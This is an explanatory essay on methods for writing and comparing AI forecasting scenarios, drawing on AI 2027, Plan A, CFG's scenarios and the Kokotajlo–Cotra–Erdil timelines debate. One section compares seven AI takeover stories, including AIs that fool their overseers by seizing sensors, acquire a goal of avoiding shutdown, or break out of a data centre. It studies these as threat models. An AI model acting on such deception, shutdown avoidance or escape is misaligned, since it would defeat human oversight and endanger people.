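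Kokotajlo describes workshops where people had three hours to write scenarios and another hour to read them. The organisers printed the scenarios and taped them to a wall in order from fastest to slowest, so that people could walk along and read them. The organiser can then form groups of three by taking one author from each end and one from the middle, so that every group has something to disagree about.

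Clarification is worth separating from criticism, although none of the published formats clearly does this. The 2021 invitation gave two examples of useful comments. One was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?", which is an objection in the form of a question. The other asked an author to say more about why and how twenty nations had promised not to build a certain kind of AI. An author can answer the second without defending anything, and the answer may make the objection unnecessary. A group that starts with objections can easily spend half an hour criticizing something the author didn't mean.

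The credences were the least popular part of the 2024 design, at least among the students who dropped them, probably because there were so many. In a group of three, each person reads two scenarios and answers three questions at each of the five stages in both, which makes 30 estimates. The credences are still worth keeping, because they show which stage a reader finds surprising. Suppose a reader expects superintelligence in 2045. If events followed Fast Research to the end of 2027, when AI runs most experiments at one company, the reader would change this to 2041. If events followed it to the end of 2028, when research goes several times as fast, the reader would say 2031. The reader evidently doubts the speed-up much more than the automation. Asking one question at two stages of each scenario takes only four estimates and still shows this. Asking for the probability that a whole scenario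 will come true is much less useful, because the answer for any detailed scenario is close to zero.

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project suggests two questions that also work well for criticism. The first is what happens next. The second is whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every government and company has already done what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. In Slow Spread, for example, one could ask why no new firm built around AI takes customers from the firms that are slow to reorganise. A commenter on the post objected that leaders often act on ego or whim, citing American tariffs. The post allows for this, provided the scenario's author gives the reason whenever someone acts against their own interests.

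Authors should keep their first draft and, when they revise it, mark what they changed and why. Otherwise, nobody can tell later whether someone moved a date because of a good argument or because two colleagues looked doubtful. The second kind of change makes the scenarios more alike without the author having learned anything.

### Whether the discussion is worth the time

The survey result is awkward for a group that wants to compare scenarios, because it needs people to do more than write them. But the evidence is thin, since it is only the organisers' summary of 23 replies about what participants found valuable, which may differ from what improved their forecasts. The participants may also have been unusual. One of the organisers thought the workshop was useful mostly because it made people do something they already wanted to do, and such people would naturally prefer the writing. The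 group also gets some of the benefit of discussion in later weeks, for example from a list of disagreements to look into, and a survey on the day would hardly measure that.

The discussion may also have been badly designed, with too many numbers to fill in and drafts that were barely finished. The students kept a good deal of discussion, mixed it with the writing, and found the day very useful. It probably makes sense to protect the writing time if the day runs late, and to limit the discussion to questions that reading has not settled. Comparing the first and second credences gives the group some evidence of its own about whether the discussion helped. If nobody changed their numbers or rewrote anything of substance, the group could exchange scenarios and comments by email next time. Unchanged numbers don't prove that the hour was wasted, however, since two people can keep their forecasts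 and still understand much better why they differ.

### Publishing the scenarios and inviting rivals

Publishing the scenarios lets outsiders find mistakes and hold authors to what they wrote, but it may make participants more cautious. Only six people from the 2024 workshop agreed to share their scenarios publicly, three of them anonymously. Kokotajlo could not post the scenarios from the wall because those workshops followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. He would most like to read scenarios by employees of AI companies, who presumably have the most to lose by signing one. A group can let each author choose whether to publish, and decide before the writing starts who will see the results. Those who don't want to publish can give the organiser a dated copy.

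The AI Futures Project offered $100 for finding an error in *AI 2027*, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It named three existing works that would have qualified, among them *A History of the Future* by L Rudolf L. Kokotajlo described two of the 15 or so entries. In one, life went on as normal until a superintelligence suddenly broke out of its data centre and took over. In the other, the Pope gave a speech and the world moved to global governance. He marked both down for plausibility, though he granted that either might happen. Other entries skipped large parts of the timeline or left important questions open.

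The judges had written the scenario that the entries were meant to rival, so they may have found entries implausible partly because they differed from their own. But this can't explain the missing years. More than 20 people took part in the one-day workshop in 2024, which offered no prize. This suggests that setting aside a day to work alongside others does more to get scenarios written than prize money does.

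It may also help to ask participants to write only a branch of an existing scenario. Kokotajlo encourages people to accept most of *AI 2027* and rewrite it from the point where they disagree, and the AI Futures Project reports that one writer used *AI 2027* as the starting point for *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*. A branch is quick to write and easy to compare with the original. But its author inherits every assumption made before the branch begins, so it suits someone who disagrees with one step better than someone who disagrees with the whole scenario.

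### When readers take a recommendation for a prediction

Published scenarios reach people who never saw the instructions, and they can cause a lot of confusion even when their purpose is stated clearly. One example is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than in 2030, as it would have without the agreement. The introduction says in bold type that this is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". It adds that the AI Futures Project doesn't expect anyone to carry out the plan, but that the effects it describes if someone does are predictions.

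In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for *AI 2040*, explains how the scenario works. The US makes only good choices by stipulation, while every other country has to behave believably, and even tries to thwart the US when it has reason to. Some events follow neither rule. Alexander says AI progress explodes soon after humans hand over certain powers to AI in 2040 only because the story flows better that way. He thinks that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure of safety, people should give them that time. A reader of *AI 2040* may therefore find a recommendation, a prediction and a storytelling convenience on the same page.

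Many readers of Plan A found its predictions hard to tell apart from its aspirations. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a blogger's survey of responses, lists this among the ten main criticisms, along with the complaint that the scenario is never going to happen. The researcher Richard Ngo, whom the team had paid to criticise drafts, called the result an optimistic forecast. He objected that readers can't tell what the team wants from what it included for realism, and recommended removing the dates after the agreement. The blogger replied that a story like this needs dates, and that critics would have mocked it for leaving them out. The blogger is right when it comes to comparing scenarios, because undated events are hard to line up or check. The team did publish a supplement that sorts the realistic parts from the aspirational ones, but most people who discuss a long scenario never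 read it, let alone a supplement. A label beside each main event, such as "we recommend this" or "we expect this", would probably have helped more.

Judging how realistic a recommended scenario is requires estimating both how likely people are to adopt the plan and how likely the described effects are if they do. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that Plan A or something like it has a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to its authors. Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. The two most common objections to the plan's politics are that America would never do it and that China would never do it. The first barely affects the forecast, because Plan A simply assumes that America chooses well, and its authors already think the plan will probably not happen. The second does affect the forecast, because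 Plan A claims that China would plausibly accept such an offer.

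## How to lay scenarios side by side

Once the members of a group have written their scenarios, they can put them in a table with a row for each scenario and a column for each dimension. (If there are many more dimensions than scenarios, the table is easier to read the other way round.) Fast Research and Slow Spread, the two invented scenarios, would look like this:

| Scenario | AI does most AI research at leading companies | Effect on the pace of progress | Companies release their best systems | Most workplaces |
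|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Research | From autumn 2027, at one company | About six times the 2026 pace in 2028 | No; few outsiders have used them by mid-2029 | Much the same in 2029 as in 2027 |
| Slow Spread | By the end of 2028 | Hardly any | Not stated | Use AI daily by 2031, with little reorganisation |

Slow Spread describes firms buying AI tools, so most readers would guess AI companies release their best systems, but its author may have assumed otherwise. Each author should therefore fill in the row for their own scenario, and someone else should fill in the same row from the text alone. If the two versions differ, either the scenario or the column heading is unclear. It also helps to distinguish "not stated", which means the author hasn't answered the question, from "either", which means the scenario works with any answer.

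### Dates for the same event

Two dates belong in the same column only if they refer to the same event, so the three stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish (capability, deployment and transformation) each need their own column. Computer scientists usually forecast capability, while economists usually forecast transformation.

The researcher expects AGI by 2030, and the economist expects no major effect on jobs until 2045. The researcher's date goes under capability and the economist's under transformation, which leaves two empty cells in each row. The forecasts can both be right if about 15 years pass between the first AGI and a major effect on jobs. Electricity took longer than that to raise productivity in factories. The group can find out whether the two people disagree by asking them to fill in the empty cells. If the researcher writes 2033 under transformation, the two are at least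 12 years apart on how long society takes to change. If the economist writes 2044 under capability, they also disagree about the technology.

The capability column comes first in time but is probably the hardest to check. The company that builds a system may keep it secret, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that laboratory tests can establish the broad abilities that matter most. Some people instead define advanced AI by the amount of computing used to train it, which is easier to observe but a poor substitute, because the same amount can produce systems of very different ability.

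Sorting dates this way won't remove every disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

### Seven stories of AI takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals most people would reject end up making the most important decisions about the future. By 2021 there were several well-known stories of how this might happen, and even specialists struggled to say how they differed. That year two researchers compared seven of them: three by Paul Christiano, two by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, one by Kokotajlo, and the oldest, "brain in a box", which is familiar from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

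The researchers distinguished the stories by three variables. The first is speed, or whether AI abilities jump suddenly, much faster than past progress would suggest. The second is whether a single AI system takes over or many do. The third is the kind of misalignment, or how the AI came to have the wrong goals. In outer misalignment, developers train the AI towards an objective that differs from what they want, such as fewer reported crimes rather than fewer crimes, and the AI adopts it. In inner misalignment, the AI picks up some other goal during training, such as avoiding shutdown. The last column below comes from the researchers' follow-up post on the conditions each story requires.

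| Story | Speed | Systems | Misalignment | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden | One | Outer or inner | The AI can take over from almost nothing |
| Flash economy | Sudden | Many | Outer | Developers share or leak the breakthrough quickly |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Gradual | Many | Outer, mild | Steady incentives to hand more work to AI |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Gradual | Many | Outer, worse | People respond to small disasters only with patches |
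| Production web | Gradual | Many | Outer, severe | Very strong economic pressure, despite obvious loss of control |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Gradual | Many | Inner | People keep deploying AI through worsening disasters, until a crisis |
| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage | Gradual | One | Outer or inner | One project gets far ahead of its rivals |

Three of the gradual stories would match on all three variables if the misalignment column said only "outer", but they differ in how far the training objective is from what people want. In part 1 of *What failure looks like*, the objectives are close enough that some humans may survive, though without much control. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, AIs learn to make the world look good to their overseers, and eventually find it easier to seize the cameras and sensors than to improve the world. In *Production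 web*, AIs maximise output and use up the water and oxygen that people need. When clearly different scenarios have the same row, the group should split one of the answers into narrower ones or add a column.

The table also shows which scenarios are missing. Three variables with two values each give eight combinations, and the seven stories cover all of them except the combination of a sudden jump, many systems and inner misalignment. A combination may be missing because it is impossible, or just because no one has thought about it. There is no obvious reason why this one couldn't happen.

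The researchers also listed two variables on which the stories do not differ. In all seven, the AIs can do a wide range of things and can pursue long-term plans in the physical world. These variables don't help to tell scenarios apart, but a group should list them separately as shared assumptions, because all the scenarios fail if one of these is wrong. The researchers found hardly any writing about takeover by AI with narrow abilities and asked for more. The stories also did not cover every route to disaster. In a survey, leading researchers on AI safety and governance assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability of each cause. They gave about half of the probability to brain in a box and the two parts of *What failure looks like*, a quarter to war and misuse, and a quarter to something else.

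The follow-up post concluded that gradual and sudden stories rely on different assumptions. In a gradual story, people go on deploying dangerous AI for years, often after accidents, which requires strong commercial or military pressure to continue. But the AIs can be less powerful, because they already run factories and other infrastructure by the time they turn on people. A sudden, or "brain-in-a-box", story requires little outside pressure, but its AI has to seize power starting from a very weak position. Gradual stories also need quick fixes for bad behaviour to work for a while, because otherwise the accidents would probably persuade people to stop. The fixes must then stop working for there to be a disaster.

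Someone who calls the gradual stories more realistic because they need no sudden jump also has to explain why nobody stops. The follow-up post gives precedents for both restraint and carrying on. Governments have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945, but countries kept burning fossil fuels for decades after the first good evidence of climate change.

### Striking out combinations that cannot happen

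General morphological analysis starts with the dimensions rather than with finished scenarios, so it can include futures that nobody has written about. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) describes three steps: break the problem into dimensions, list the possible values of each and form every combination, then remove the inconsistent ones. The paper uses the method to imagine the next thousand years on Earth, as a guide to what signs of alien technology astronomers might look for. One of its tables has two kinds of economy (scarcity or plenty), four kinds of politics (rule by one, few, all or none) and two kinds of society (hierarchical or distributed), which makes 16 combinations. The values are very general so that they cover systems nobody has invented yet.

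With *n* dimensions of *k* values each, there are *kⁿ* combinations, which soon become too many to read through. But if two values contradict each other, every combination that contains both is impossible, so it is enough to check pairs. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of dimensions and *k*² pairs of values within each. Five dimensions with three values each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations but only 10 × 9 = 90 pairs, and striking out one pair removes 27 combinations. With ten such dimensions, there are 59,049 combinations and 405 pairs. Checking pairs saves nothing for very small tables, because there can be more pairs than combinations. The 16 combinations of economy, politics and society, for example, contain 20 different pairs.

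Checking pairs misses values that conflict only in combinations of three or more. Deciding that a pair is inconsistent also takes judgment. Suppose one dimension includes a worldwide halt to larger training runs from 2027, and another includes AI progress at six times the 2026 pace in 2028. Many people would remove this pair, but someone who thinks better software alone can produce rapid progress would keep it. Haqq-Misra and colleagues remove combinations with *unlikely* features as well as contradictory ones. A group that wants to compare realism should record whether it removed each pair as contradictory, unlikely or uninteresting, because some members may want to debate the futures it considered unlikely.

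Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) applied the method to AI in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. They chose 14 dimensions, such as the speed of takeoff, competition between developers and the strength of international governance, with three or four values each. This gives 15,116,544 combinations but only 981 pairs of values from different dimensions. (They report 47 values, but the dimensions they multiply contain 46.) They then surveyed AI researchers, risk analysts and people from online forums and conferences on AI safety. They received 79 sets of ratings for how likely each value was, but only 42 for how much impact it would have, which many respondents found harder to judge.

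On a scale up to 100, respondents gave the highest impact to a fast takeoff (88), an arms race (86) and AI that seeks influence (84). They rated the likelihood of a fast takeoff at only 45, and thought it much more likely that several actors would hold advanced AI (66) than that one would (38). So they tended to doubt the brain-in-a-box scenario, though they considered it very dangerous. They rated the likelihood of advanced general AI arriving in 20 to 40 years at 66, in over 40 years at 43 and in under 20 years at 42. These ratings are now old, and according to Sarma and colleagues, the median date in a large survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 alone.

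The ratings show what respondents considered plausible, but the way the study combined them is less convincing. The ratings for the three arrival values add up to 151, although only one of those values can be right, so the ratings can't be probabilities. To rate a pair, Kilian and colleagues averaged the ratings of its two values. A slow transition scored 33 for likelihood and development in the United States or Europe scored 78, so the pair scored 55.5, even though it can't be more likely than a slow transition alone.

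The consistency check seems to have done little, since the paper's one example of an inconsistent pair is a value paired with itself. A program then clustered pairs with similar scores, and these clusters became the basis for the scenarios. But similar scores don't show that events could happen in the same world. The correlations may be more useful to a group comparing scenarios. For example, a fast takeoff was strongly negatively correlated with a wait of over 40 years. Such correlations suggest which assumptions people tend to hold together, but not whether one causes the other.

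### From 512 combinations to five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used nine yes-or-no factors, which gave 512 combinations, and relied on its staff's judgment instead of ratings. To keep the factors independent, CFG dropped those that mainly cause others, such as a recession or a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and those that mainly follow from others, such as job losses. This keeps a table short, but it can remove the columns that readers care about most. CFG also gave each factor a threshold, which makes two people more likely to fill in a cell the same way. For example, a clear front-runner must be at least a year ahead of its competitors.

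CFG uses four rules to exclude combinations, which together leave 210 of the 512. Only one rule removes combinations because they are contradictory. CFG assumes that, without an international agreement, there can't be a clear front-runner while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. On its own, this rule would leave 448 combinations. A Chinese company two years ahead of everyone would literally satisfy both definitions, so the rule also assumes that China won't be far ahead. The other three rules remove futures that the staff found unrealistic or less relevant to policymakers. The staff then reduced the remaining combinations to about ten by merging those whose differences wouldn't change the implications for policy.

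The published set, CFG's *The future of AI*, contains five scenarios with two endings each. The last column below gives the initial yearly growth rate of the computing used for the largest training run. CFG lowers this rate over time.

| Scenario | What happens | Endings | Initial growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI reaches technical limits and settles into narrow uses | A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem | 2.5-fold |
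| Big AI | A few companies sell capable agents and dominate the market | The agent economy; Silicon blackmail | 3-fold |
| Diplomacy | A major AI incident slows development | Licensed utopia; Unstable pause | 3.25-fold |
| Arms race | States compete for the most advanced AI | Hot war; Multipolar world | 3.25-fold |
| Take-off | AI fully automates AI research and becomes superintelligent | The cognitive revolution; Loss of control | 3.5-fold |

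CFG introduces its five scenarios with two main variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor or several lead development. These allow only four combinations, so at least two scenarios must share a combination and differ in some other way. Diplomacy and Arms race follow the same path until 2027, when an AI incident changes the course of Diplomacy and a state-backed training run changes the course of Arms race.

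Some differences came from outside the nine factors. The staff first assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, and added the ending without a war after outside experts suggested that rival states might act more cautiously. They also revised an ending of Take-off after Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive models. A group should therefore expect to add columns after reading the scenarios closely, even if it chose the first ones carefully.

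### What a table leaves out

The two endings of *Plateau* share a history until 2027, when the leading company tries a training run five times larger than that of any public model. In *A bright winter*, the run brings only modest gains and investors leave. In *Decentralised mayhem*, the run succeeds, and within months a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download. A research group then removes the model's safeguards, and hackers use it to attack businesses and local governments. A table can record that powerful models were freely available and that large-scale misuse occurred, but it doesn't show that the release made the misuse possible, or that which ending followed depended on the result of one training run.

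*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) makes a similar point about morphological analysis, which produces an end state rather than a sequence of events. Its example is an oil embargo. A cartel has to be united to impose an embargo and keep it in force, but may split later. Suppose a table has one column for whether there is an embargo and another for whether the cartel splits. If the group rules out the combination of an embargo and a split, it loses the scenario in which the cartel lifts the embargo and then splits. If the group keeps the combination, it also allows a scenario in which the embargo continues after the split.

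Their alternative is a program that builds chains of events from rules about what each actor can do. It started from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021, allowed up to five events, and produced eight outcomes. Across those outcomes, five pairs of countries went to war, and three of those pairs had actually done so by January 2026. This is encouraging, but the paper appeared after those wars, so the researchers knew about them when they tested the program.

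A group can keep track of order and causes without a program by putting dates in the cells and writing a short chain under the table for each scenario, such as "a company releases its model, attackers remove the safeguards, small firms lose their data". When two scenarios have similar rows, comparing the chains may show that the same events have different causes in each. Evidence against one causal explanation may not weaken the other.

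### Which dimensions to use

The right dimensions depend on what the group wants to find out. The takeover table separates ways people could lose control, and CFG's factors separate futures that call for different policies. Sarma and colleagues wanted to explain why experts give different dates, so they reduced expert positions to answers on their three cruxes of capability, diffusion and takeoff. The capability crux covers both whether larger systems will keep getting better and whether those gains lead to general intelligence.

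| Position | Capability | Diffusion | Takeoff | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Current designs suffice, with small improvements | Probably rapid | Fast, because AI speeds up AI research | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocate, nearer end | Scaling helps, but some new designs are necessary | Uncertain | Gradual | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm shift advocate, sceptical end | Current methods reach fundamental limits | Not stated | Too early to ask | 2050s or later |
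| Economic sceptic | Progress may be fast | Slow | May be fast in laboratories without reaching the economy | 2040s or later |

This is a good starting point for many comparisons, including one between *AI 2027*, which Sarma and colleagues treat as the most detailed public case for scaling maximalism, and *AI as Normal Technology*, which they cite for economic scepticism. But the last column mixes two of their stages. The economic sceptic's date is for economic transformation, while the others are for AGI, so the sceptic may expect AGI as early as the maximalist.

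The four positions also leave out some combinations. Sarma and colleagues describe three views of takeoff: gradual, rapid, and one in which hardware, data or missing ideas hold AI back even after it automates research. None of the four positions includes the last view, although Slow Spread assumes it. Two answers on capability, two on diffusion and three on takeoff would give 12 combinations. A participant whose view isn't in the four rows should add a row instead of choosing the nearest one.

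The three questions hardly cover who controls the systems or whether the systems share their developers' goals, so a brain-in-a-box disaster and a future in which one superintelligence cures most diseases could have the same answers in all three columns. Other researchers at RAND compare AGI futures partly by how centralised AI ownership is, and a group worried about power or safety will need a similar column.

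The columns may also depend on each other. People who expect a gradual takeoff generally think the economy will change as AI improves, while people who expect a rapid one think AI labs could get far ahead of everyone else. If an author changes their answer on takeoff during the discussion, someone should ask whether they would also change their answer on diffusion.

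## How to find the assumptions that cause the disagreement

A table of scenarios usually shows more differences than a group can discuss in an afternoon, and most of them hardly affect the outcome. Two tests help to find the ones that do. The group can swap one assumption in a scenario for its counterpart in another and see whether the outcome changes. It can also ask each person how much their credence would change if a particular stage came true. The two tests often give different results, because the first shows what a scenario depends on and the second shows what would change people's minds.

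### Swapping one assumption

The group first has to choose an outcome, because an assumption can matter for one outcome and not for another. Suppose it wants to know whether superintelligence will exist by the end of 2031. In Fast Research, AI takes over most research at one company in autumn 2027, and superintelligence follows in the middle of 2029. If AI takes over most research at the end of 2028 instead, as in Slow Spread, superintelligence comes in the second half of 2030, so the answer is still yes. Letting the public use the best systems doesn't change the answer either, though it matters a good deal for predicting when the government will find out. But if research hardly speeds up, the answer is probably no.

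Testing assumptions one at a time can mislead. In Slow Spread, research doesn't speed up because chips are scarce and experiments take weeks. Removing only one of these limits may change nothing, because the other still slows research. A group could then conclude that neither assumption matters, although removing both would turn Slow Spread into something like Fast Research. When two assumptions limit the same thing, the group should swap both together as well as each alone.

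*AI Timelines*, a written debate that Habryka organized in November 2023, shows how much of a disagreement swapping one assumption can explain. The Scenario Forecasting Workshop later drew on it. The participants had each spent hundreds of hours on the subject: Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Ege Erdil of Epoch, a research group that studies AI trends. They wrote to one another for three hours, mainly about when AI would be able to do 99 percent of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

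Cotra and Kokotajlo both started from models like Tom Davidson's, which estimate how much computing AGI requires and when developers will have it. Erdil gave a 50 percent chance that in 30 years he would think Davidson's model had captured all or most of what mattered. He said that if he were sure the model was basically right, he would probably agree with Cotra. If it was wrong in some important way, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected it much later. So most of the 27 years between Erdil's median and Cotra's came from the assumption that such a model is basically right, which appears in neither person's description of the 2030s.

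Cotra and Kokotajlo differed mainly on how much computing and tedious engineering the first such AI would need. In 2023, developers could still build much larger systems just by spending more money, but within a few years they would reach a limit where they also had to wait for more chip factories and data centres. An AI that needs slightly less computing than that limit could arrive soon, but needing slightly more might delay it by many years. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that such an AI would be built before developers reached the limit, while Cotra put the chance at about 25 percent. A modest disagreement about computing can therefore look like a huge disagreement about the future, so it helps to test a small change to an assumption as well as a complete swap.

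Whether an assumption matters also depends on who is arguing. Kokotajlo had assumed that governments and companies wouldn't slow AI down by more than a year. He hadn't examined this much because he usually argued with people whose dates were decades later than his. A delay of two or three years explains little of the gap between forecasts of 2027 and 2063, but it could matter a great deal to two people who both expect AGI before 2030.

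### How far each credence would move

Near the end of the debate, Kokotajlo wrote a short scenario and asked for everyone's credence in "AGI by 2027" at each stage. The scenario was a thought experiment to find out which events would surprise people, and his median forecast was about a year slower.

| Stage | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early 2024 | A company releases a model better than GPT-4 that can read a screen and operate a keyboard and mouse |
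| 2 | Mid to late 2024 | The company trains it as a general assistant that can work on a task in the background |
| 3 | Early 2025 | A bigger model plays board games and some video games decently on the first try |
| 4 | Mid to late 2025 | Millions of people treat a newer model as a colleague; researchers at AI companies are about twice as productive |
| 5 | Early 2026 | The next model does nearly all the AI research inside its company, according to leaks |
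| 6 | Mid to late 2026 | Superintelligent AGI exists, by any definition |

Odds are better than percentages for comparing the answers. A move from 6 to 12 percent is smaller in percentage points than a move from 50 to 65, but it doubles the person's credence. A stage's effect can be measured by dividing the odds after it by the odds before it, where a credence of *p* is odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). A credence of 30 percent is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43, and 95 percent is odds of 95 to 5, or 19, so moving from 30 to 95 percent multiplies the odds by 44. By Bayes' rule, this factor is how many times more likely the person thinks the stage is if AGI comes by 2027 than if it doesn't, given everything that has happened so far. A factor of 1 means that the person considers the stage no evidence either way.

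| Credence in AGI by 2027 | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before stage 1 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| After stage 1 | 50% (× 1.0) | 28% (× 1.6) | 6% (× 1.0) |
| After stage 2 | 65% (× 1.9) | 37% (× 1.5) | 12% (× 2.1) |
| After stage 3 | 70% (× 1.3) | 50% (× 1.7) | 15% (× 1.3) |
| After stage 4 | 90% (× 3.9) | 75% (× 3.0) | 30% (× 2.4) |
| After stage 5 | 95% (× 2.1) | 87% (× 2.2) | 95% (× 44) |

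All three react similarly to the first four stages, which together multiply Kokotajlo's odds by 9, Cotra's by 12 and Erdil's by about 7. Nearly two years of rapid progress would have made each of them expect AGI sooner without bringing Kokotajlo and Erdil any closer together. Kokotajlo's odds were 16 times Erdil's at the start and 21 times after stage 4.

They also disagreed about whether the early stages would happen on time. Erdil gave AGI by 2027 a 6 percent chance overall, but 30 percent if the first four stages came true, so he can't have given those stages more than a 20 percent chance (20 percent of 30 percent is already 6 percent). The same calculation gives a ceiling of 27 percent for Cotra and 56 percent for Kokotajlo. But even assuming those stages came true, their credences were still 60 points apart, so most of the remaining disagreement must have been about the step from very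 useful assistants to AGI.

Stage 5 seems to be the source of the disagreement, because it multiplies Erdil's odds by about 44 and the others' by only about 2. After it, Erdil and Kokotajlo agree exactly. The factor of 44 is imprecise because odds change quickly near 100 percent, and it would have been 21 if Erdil had said 90 percent instead of 95. Either factor would seem to be a good reason for the group to use its remaining time to discuss whether AI will soon do nearly all AI research.

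### What stage 5 meant

Much of that difference came from the wording. The scenario described the new model as "basically doing all the work by itself", with people watching the results and making suggestions. Erdil took this to mean that AI could do nearly all the work of running an AI company. He couldn't imagine an AI doing that without already being AGI, so his 95 percent followed almost by definition. Cotra had taken it to mean that AI did the research as ordinary staff, with people managing it.

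Erdil said his figure would be lower than 95 percent on Cotra's reading. If AI could automate research but couldn't take over the other jobs at the company, his figure might rise only slightly from the 30 percent of stage 4, or not at all. A rise from 30 to 35 percent would multiply his odds by 1.3. Stage 5 would then affect his odds less than it affected the others', although it had seemed to affect his about 20 times as much as theirs. He and Kokotajlo would also be further apart than ever, at roughly 35 and 95 percent, even though they agreed at this stage in the first set of numbers.

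The vague sentence made one disagreement look like another. On the first reading, the disagreement is about whether AI will automate AI research. On the second, it is about what follows if that happens, especially whether an AI that is good at research will soon be good at everything else. Someone could look for evidence on either question, but would need different evidence for each.

Stage 3 had a similar problem. Cotra pointed out that someone with Erdil's views should care how the model had learned to play games, since a model trained on very similar games wouldn't have shown much. The stage moved Erdil's odds by a factor of only 1.3, apparently because he assumed that the games resembled ones the model had seen. "AGI" was unclear too, and Erdil said that his exact figure would depend on what it meant. Kokotajlo, who had written the scenario in a hurry, agreed that it needed to be more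 precise.

A group can catch most such problems by having everyone write one sentence about what they imagine happening at a given stage, and only then give a number for it. When one person's factor is far from everyone else's, the group should check the wording before debating the substance. Here, the group could split stage 5 into one stage where an AI does the research under human managers and a later one where an AI could run the whole company, then ask for credences again.

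### A crux for some people and not for others

Erdil also described his median scenario. Developers would keep building larger systems for five to ten years, until they ran short of chips and other supplies. Better software would continue to help, but more slowly. AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years, and a single AI company might earn about $30 billion a year within ten (progress has since been much faster than this). The AI industry would resemble the technology industry of 2023, which was valuable but hadn't transformed the economy. AI systems would still lose track of long chains of reasoning, fail to debug complicated code and be poor at judging which research was promising. Engineers would fix these faults over decades.

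Cotra thought both this world and Kokotajlo's were plausible. She gave 25 percent to Kokotajlo's world or something faster, 15 percent to Erdil's or something slower, and the remaining 60 percent to the futures in between. The gap between her 25 percent and Kokotajlo's 50 seemed to her hard to argue about, because it amounted to about one bit of evidence, roughly enough to double a credence. (In odds, the gap is a factor of three.) People can find that much evidence almost anywhere, and it is difficult to show that someone else has misjudged it. When two people differ by no more than this, a group will usually learn more by moving on to another pair of people.

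Erdil had doubts partly because AI systems in 2023 had nothing like transfer learning, the ability to use what one has learned in one kind of task to pick up a very different kind quickly. Cotra gave the example of humans, who evolved to hunt antelope on the savannah and now run companies with the same brains. One participant proposed a test in which developers train an AI on many video games, all of them platform games, point-and-click adventures or visual novels, and then see whether it can play a first-person shooter decently after the equivalent of an hour's practice. Erdil said that seeing an AI do this in 2025 would change his dates substantially. In the summary that all three approved, Habryka wrote that Erdil's dates would become more like Cotra's.

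Cotra didn't expect transfer this good soon, but she didn't think AI research needed it. She thought developers could train an AI directly to do research, much as evolution gave grizzly bears an instinct for catching salmon. Still, she expected the lack of transfer to cause many small problems, so if good transfer appeared, she would move towards Kokotajlo's dates. Kokotajlo didn't consider transfer a crux, since he expected developers to reach AGI without it.

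An impressive result on the video-game test would therefore move Erdil towards Cotra and Cotra towards Kokotajlo. A failure would move hardly anyone, because Erdil and Cotra expected one and Kokotajlo thought it unimportant. In a comment under the debate, Kokotajlo described a test he and Erdil had devised that would be informative whichever way it turned out. Kokotajlo had many ideas for machine-learning experiments but couldn't program. He expected that AI assistants would probably be able to build and run most of them for him within four years, while Erdil, by Kokotajlo's account, thought this unlikely within 15. If it happened within four years, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view, and if it didn't, Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's. This test is also easier to judge than most of the six stages, because Kokotajlo would know whether his experiments were getting done.

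### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

More people with more time might find better cruxes, but an attempt earlier in 2023 found only weak ones. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament that preceded it, in which specialists and skilled general forecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more worried, especially about AI. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much.

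Some critics thought the two sides simply hadn't engaged with each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The researchers, most of them from the Forecasting Research Institute, recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it would. They defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

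| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 specialists | 11 specialists |
| Median time spent over eight weeks | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median credence in catastrophe at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median credence at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

Even this small movement wasn't all due to the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their credence, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since members of each group could summarise the other side's best arguments well. Still, three concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics, and one sceptic said the same of the concerned group.

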